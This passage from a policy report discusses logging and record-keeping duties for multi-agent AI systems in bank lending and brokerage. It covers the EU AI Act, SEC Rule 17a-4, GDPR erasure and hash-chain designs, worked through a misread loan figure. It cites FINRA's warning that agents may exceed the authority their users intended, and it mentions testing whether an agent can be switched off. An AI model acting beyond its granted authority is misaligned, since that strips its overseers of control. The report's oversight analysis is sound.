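For a covered loan, the Act leaves much of the logs' content unspecified. Article 12 lists minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric systems, such as the time of each use, but not for credit scoring. The simplified trace of the loan, in which every step has the status "OK", would arguably not meet the general aim of identifying risks, because nobody could use it to find the misread page. A bank could still argue that it had recorded every event.

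What the logs should cover also depends on which agents count as part of the high-risk system. If all five loan agents form one system, the logs should include the document agent's work. If only the credit agent counts, because it alone assesses creditworthiness, a bank might log that agent thoroughly and treat the document agent as ordinary office software. The log would then show that the credit agent received the £12m figure, but not the page it came from. Treating all five agents as one system fits the purpose of the Act better, since the credit agent's result depends on what the document agent extracted.

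The six-month minimum is short for lending. The bank could have deleted the wholesaler's logs two months before the default, unless other financial rules required it to keep them. When a supplier provides the system, the bank and the supplier each have to keep only the logs they control.

### Binding duties for US brokers

Older US rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, may already apply to some agents. The rules would cover a bank's brokerage business but not its ordinary lending.

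Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker-dealer to keep the communications it sends and receives that relate to its business, including "inter-office memoranda and communications". The firm must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

The rule doesn't mention messages between software agents, so whether it applies to them is a matter of interpretation. Suppose a client agent writes to a trading agent, "Client 88 wants to sell the bond before Friday", and the trading agent sells it. If two employees had exchanged this message by chat, the firm would clearly have to keep it. The agents' message has the same content and effect, which is the best argument for treating it as a communication.

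The argument against this is that programs have always passed data to each other, and firms don't file every call between two parts of a trading system as an inter-office communication. A rule that covered every exchange between agents would also cover a request for today's date. It seems more sensible to decide by what the message does. A firm would be prudent to keep any message in which an agent passes on a customer's wishes, recommends a trade, gives an instruction or approves one. Separate SEC rules on order records may require the firm to keep some of this information anyway.

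The SEC lets a firm either keep its records in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a complete audit trail with the time of every change and deletion. With the second option, the firm must be able to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone wouldn't be enough. If somebody replaced £12m with £1.2m, the chain could reveal that the record had changed, but the firm couldn't use it to recover the original figure.

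The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and that agents may exceed the authority their users intended to give them. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, monitor their access to systems and data, and decide where to require human involvement. The report creates no new duties and doesn't settle whether messages between agents count as communications.

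### How detailed the rules should be

The finance industry generally prefers broad principles. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, responded to the June consultation in July. GFMA (2026) asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its approach principles-based, proportionate and neutral between technologies, and argued that authorities shouldn't turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. It welcomed the freedom to adapt existing controls and asked international bodies to coordinate so that firms wouldn't face conflicting rules. GFMA's *Global Correspondence* describes the response as generally supportive.

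The technology partly supports this argument. If a rule had required banks to store prompts in a field named `gen_ai.prompt`, it would now be out of date, because OpenTelemetry has removed that field. A detailed rule could also make a bank spend as much on the records of an agent that books meeting rooms as on those of one that approves loans. A bank that operates in 30 countries could also have to keep the same facts in several incompatible formats.

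But a bank can satisfy a broad principle with records that nobody can use to answer questions. "Maintain appropriate documentation" could mean either a decision record with a pointer to page 7, or a folder of policies plus a trace without any text. The bank would learn which one its supervisor meant only after something went wrong.

Some individuals who responded to the consultation wanted more precision without prescribed technology. Devin proposed that firms should have evidence for each decision in which they materially rely on AI, including decisions on credit, market execution and compliance. Lower-risk office uses wouldn't carry the same burden, and the board wouldn't have to prescribe any product or technical design. Stephen T recommended five additions that would "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". One is that firms should test whether they can switch off an important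 agent instead of assuming that they can.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the practices comprehensive and generally clear, though others thought they lacked clarity.

The proposal for evidence on each decision meets most of GFMA's objection, because a supervisor can test a result without specifying how the bank achieves it. The supervisor could pick ten loans at random and give the bank two days to produce the source of every important figure, the versions of the agents and rules, and the name of whoever approved each exception. A bank could pass with any tracing tool and any field names, but would fail if it had kept only a sample of its traces. Banks would still bear the cost of fragmentation if every country chose a different list of questions, and GFMA's call for coordination is strongest on this point.

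### Full logs and data protection

A record good enough to explain the loan contains a lot of personal information. The identity agent reads the directors' passports, the accounts may name staff and customers, and the model's output may include speculation about a director's honesty that bank staff would not put in a letter. Agents also resend earlier text with each model call, so one passport number can end up in a dozen places.

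In the EU and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its erasure. A bank can refuse to erase data that it is legally required to keep or needs for legal claims. That exception covers a record of why the bank lent £600,000, but it would be hard to use it to justify keeping every agent's prompts indefinitely in case they prove useful.

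The two sets of rules are therefore compatible in principle, and the AI Act's minimum periods for keeping logs do not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Applying them together is difficult in practice because the bank has to decide what is necessary before it knows what will go wrong.

It can reduce the conflict by treating different parts of the record differently. The periods below are illustrations and don't come from any law.

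| Part of the record | Who can read it | How long the bank keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, identifiers, versions and statuses | Engineers | Seven years |
| Figures, page references and rules behind the decision | Credit reviewers and investigators | Until six years after the loan ends |
| Full prompts and stated reasoning | Investigators with an open case | Two years |
| Passport scans | The identity team | In the identity system only; the log contains a reference |

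With this arrangement, an engineer could find out why the document agent was slow without seeing the wholesaler's accounts. When a loan defaults or a customer complains, the bank should suspend deletion of that case's records. It should also log who reads the sensitive parts, because a record of every customer's finances could tempt curious staff as well as thieves.

Replacing names with codes also helps, if the bank stores the list linking names to codes separately. The data usually remains personal data for the bank, since the bank can still reconnect it to the names. Automatic masking needs more care, because a program that blanks out long numbers to hide the directors' passport details might also blank out the revenue figure, which is evidence about the loan.

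#### Deleting data from a hash chain

Erasure and hash chains seem incompatible. If the bank deletes a director's name from entry 40, that entry's hash no longer matches its content, and the deletion looks like tampering.

The bank can avoid this by keeping personal data outside the chain:

1. It stores the text in a separate database, together with a long random number.
2. It computes a hash of the text and the random number together, and puts only this hash in the chain.
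3. To erase the data, it deletes the text and the random number. The chain still passes every check, because its own entries haven't changed.

The random number is necessary because short facts are easy to guess. The wholesaler's revenue, rounded to the nearest £1,000 and known to be under £100m, has only 100,000 possible values. If the chain contained a plain hash of the revenue, an ordinary computer could hash every value in well under a second and find the match. Guessing becomes infeasible if the revenue is hashed with a long random number that nobody still has.

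Another method is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased. Backup copies become unreadable at the same time, provided that nobody kept a copy of the key. With both methods, the chain still shows that an entry existed and when it reached the log. The bank should also log the deletion and the reason for it, so that a later investigator can tell lawful erasure from a cover-up.

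Whatever the method, deletion limits what the bank can find out later. If it had erased the full prompts after six months and kept the figures and page references, an investigator at month eight could still open page 7 and see that the document agent had turned £1.2m into £12m. But the investigator would find it much harder to tell whether the model had misread the page or a script had removed the decimal point, and therefore what to fix.
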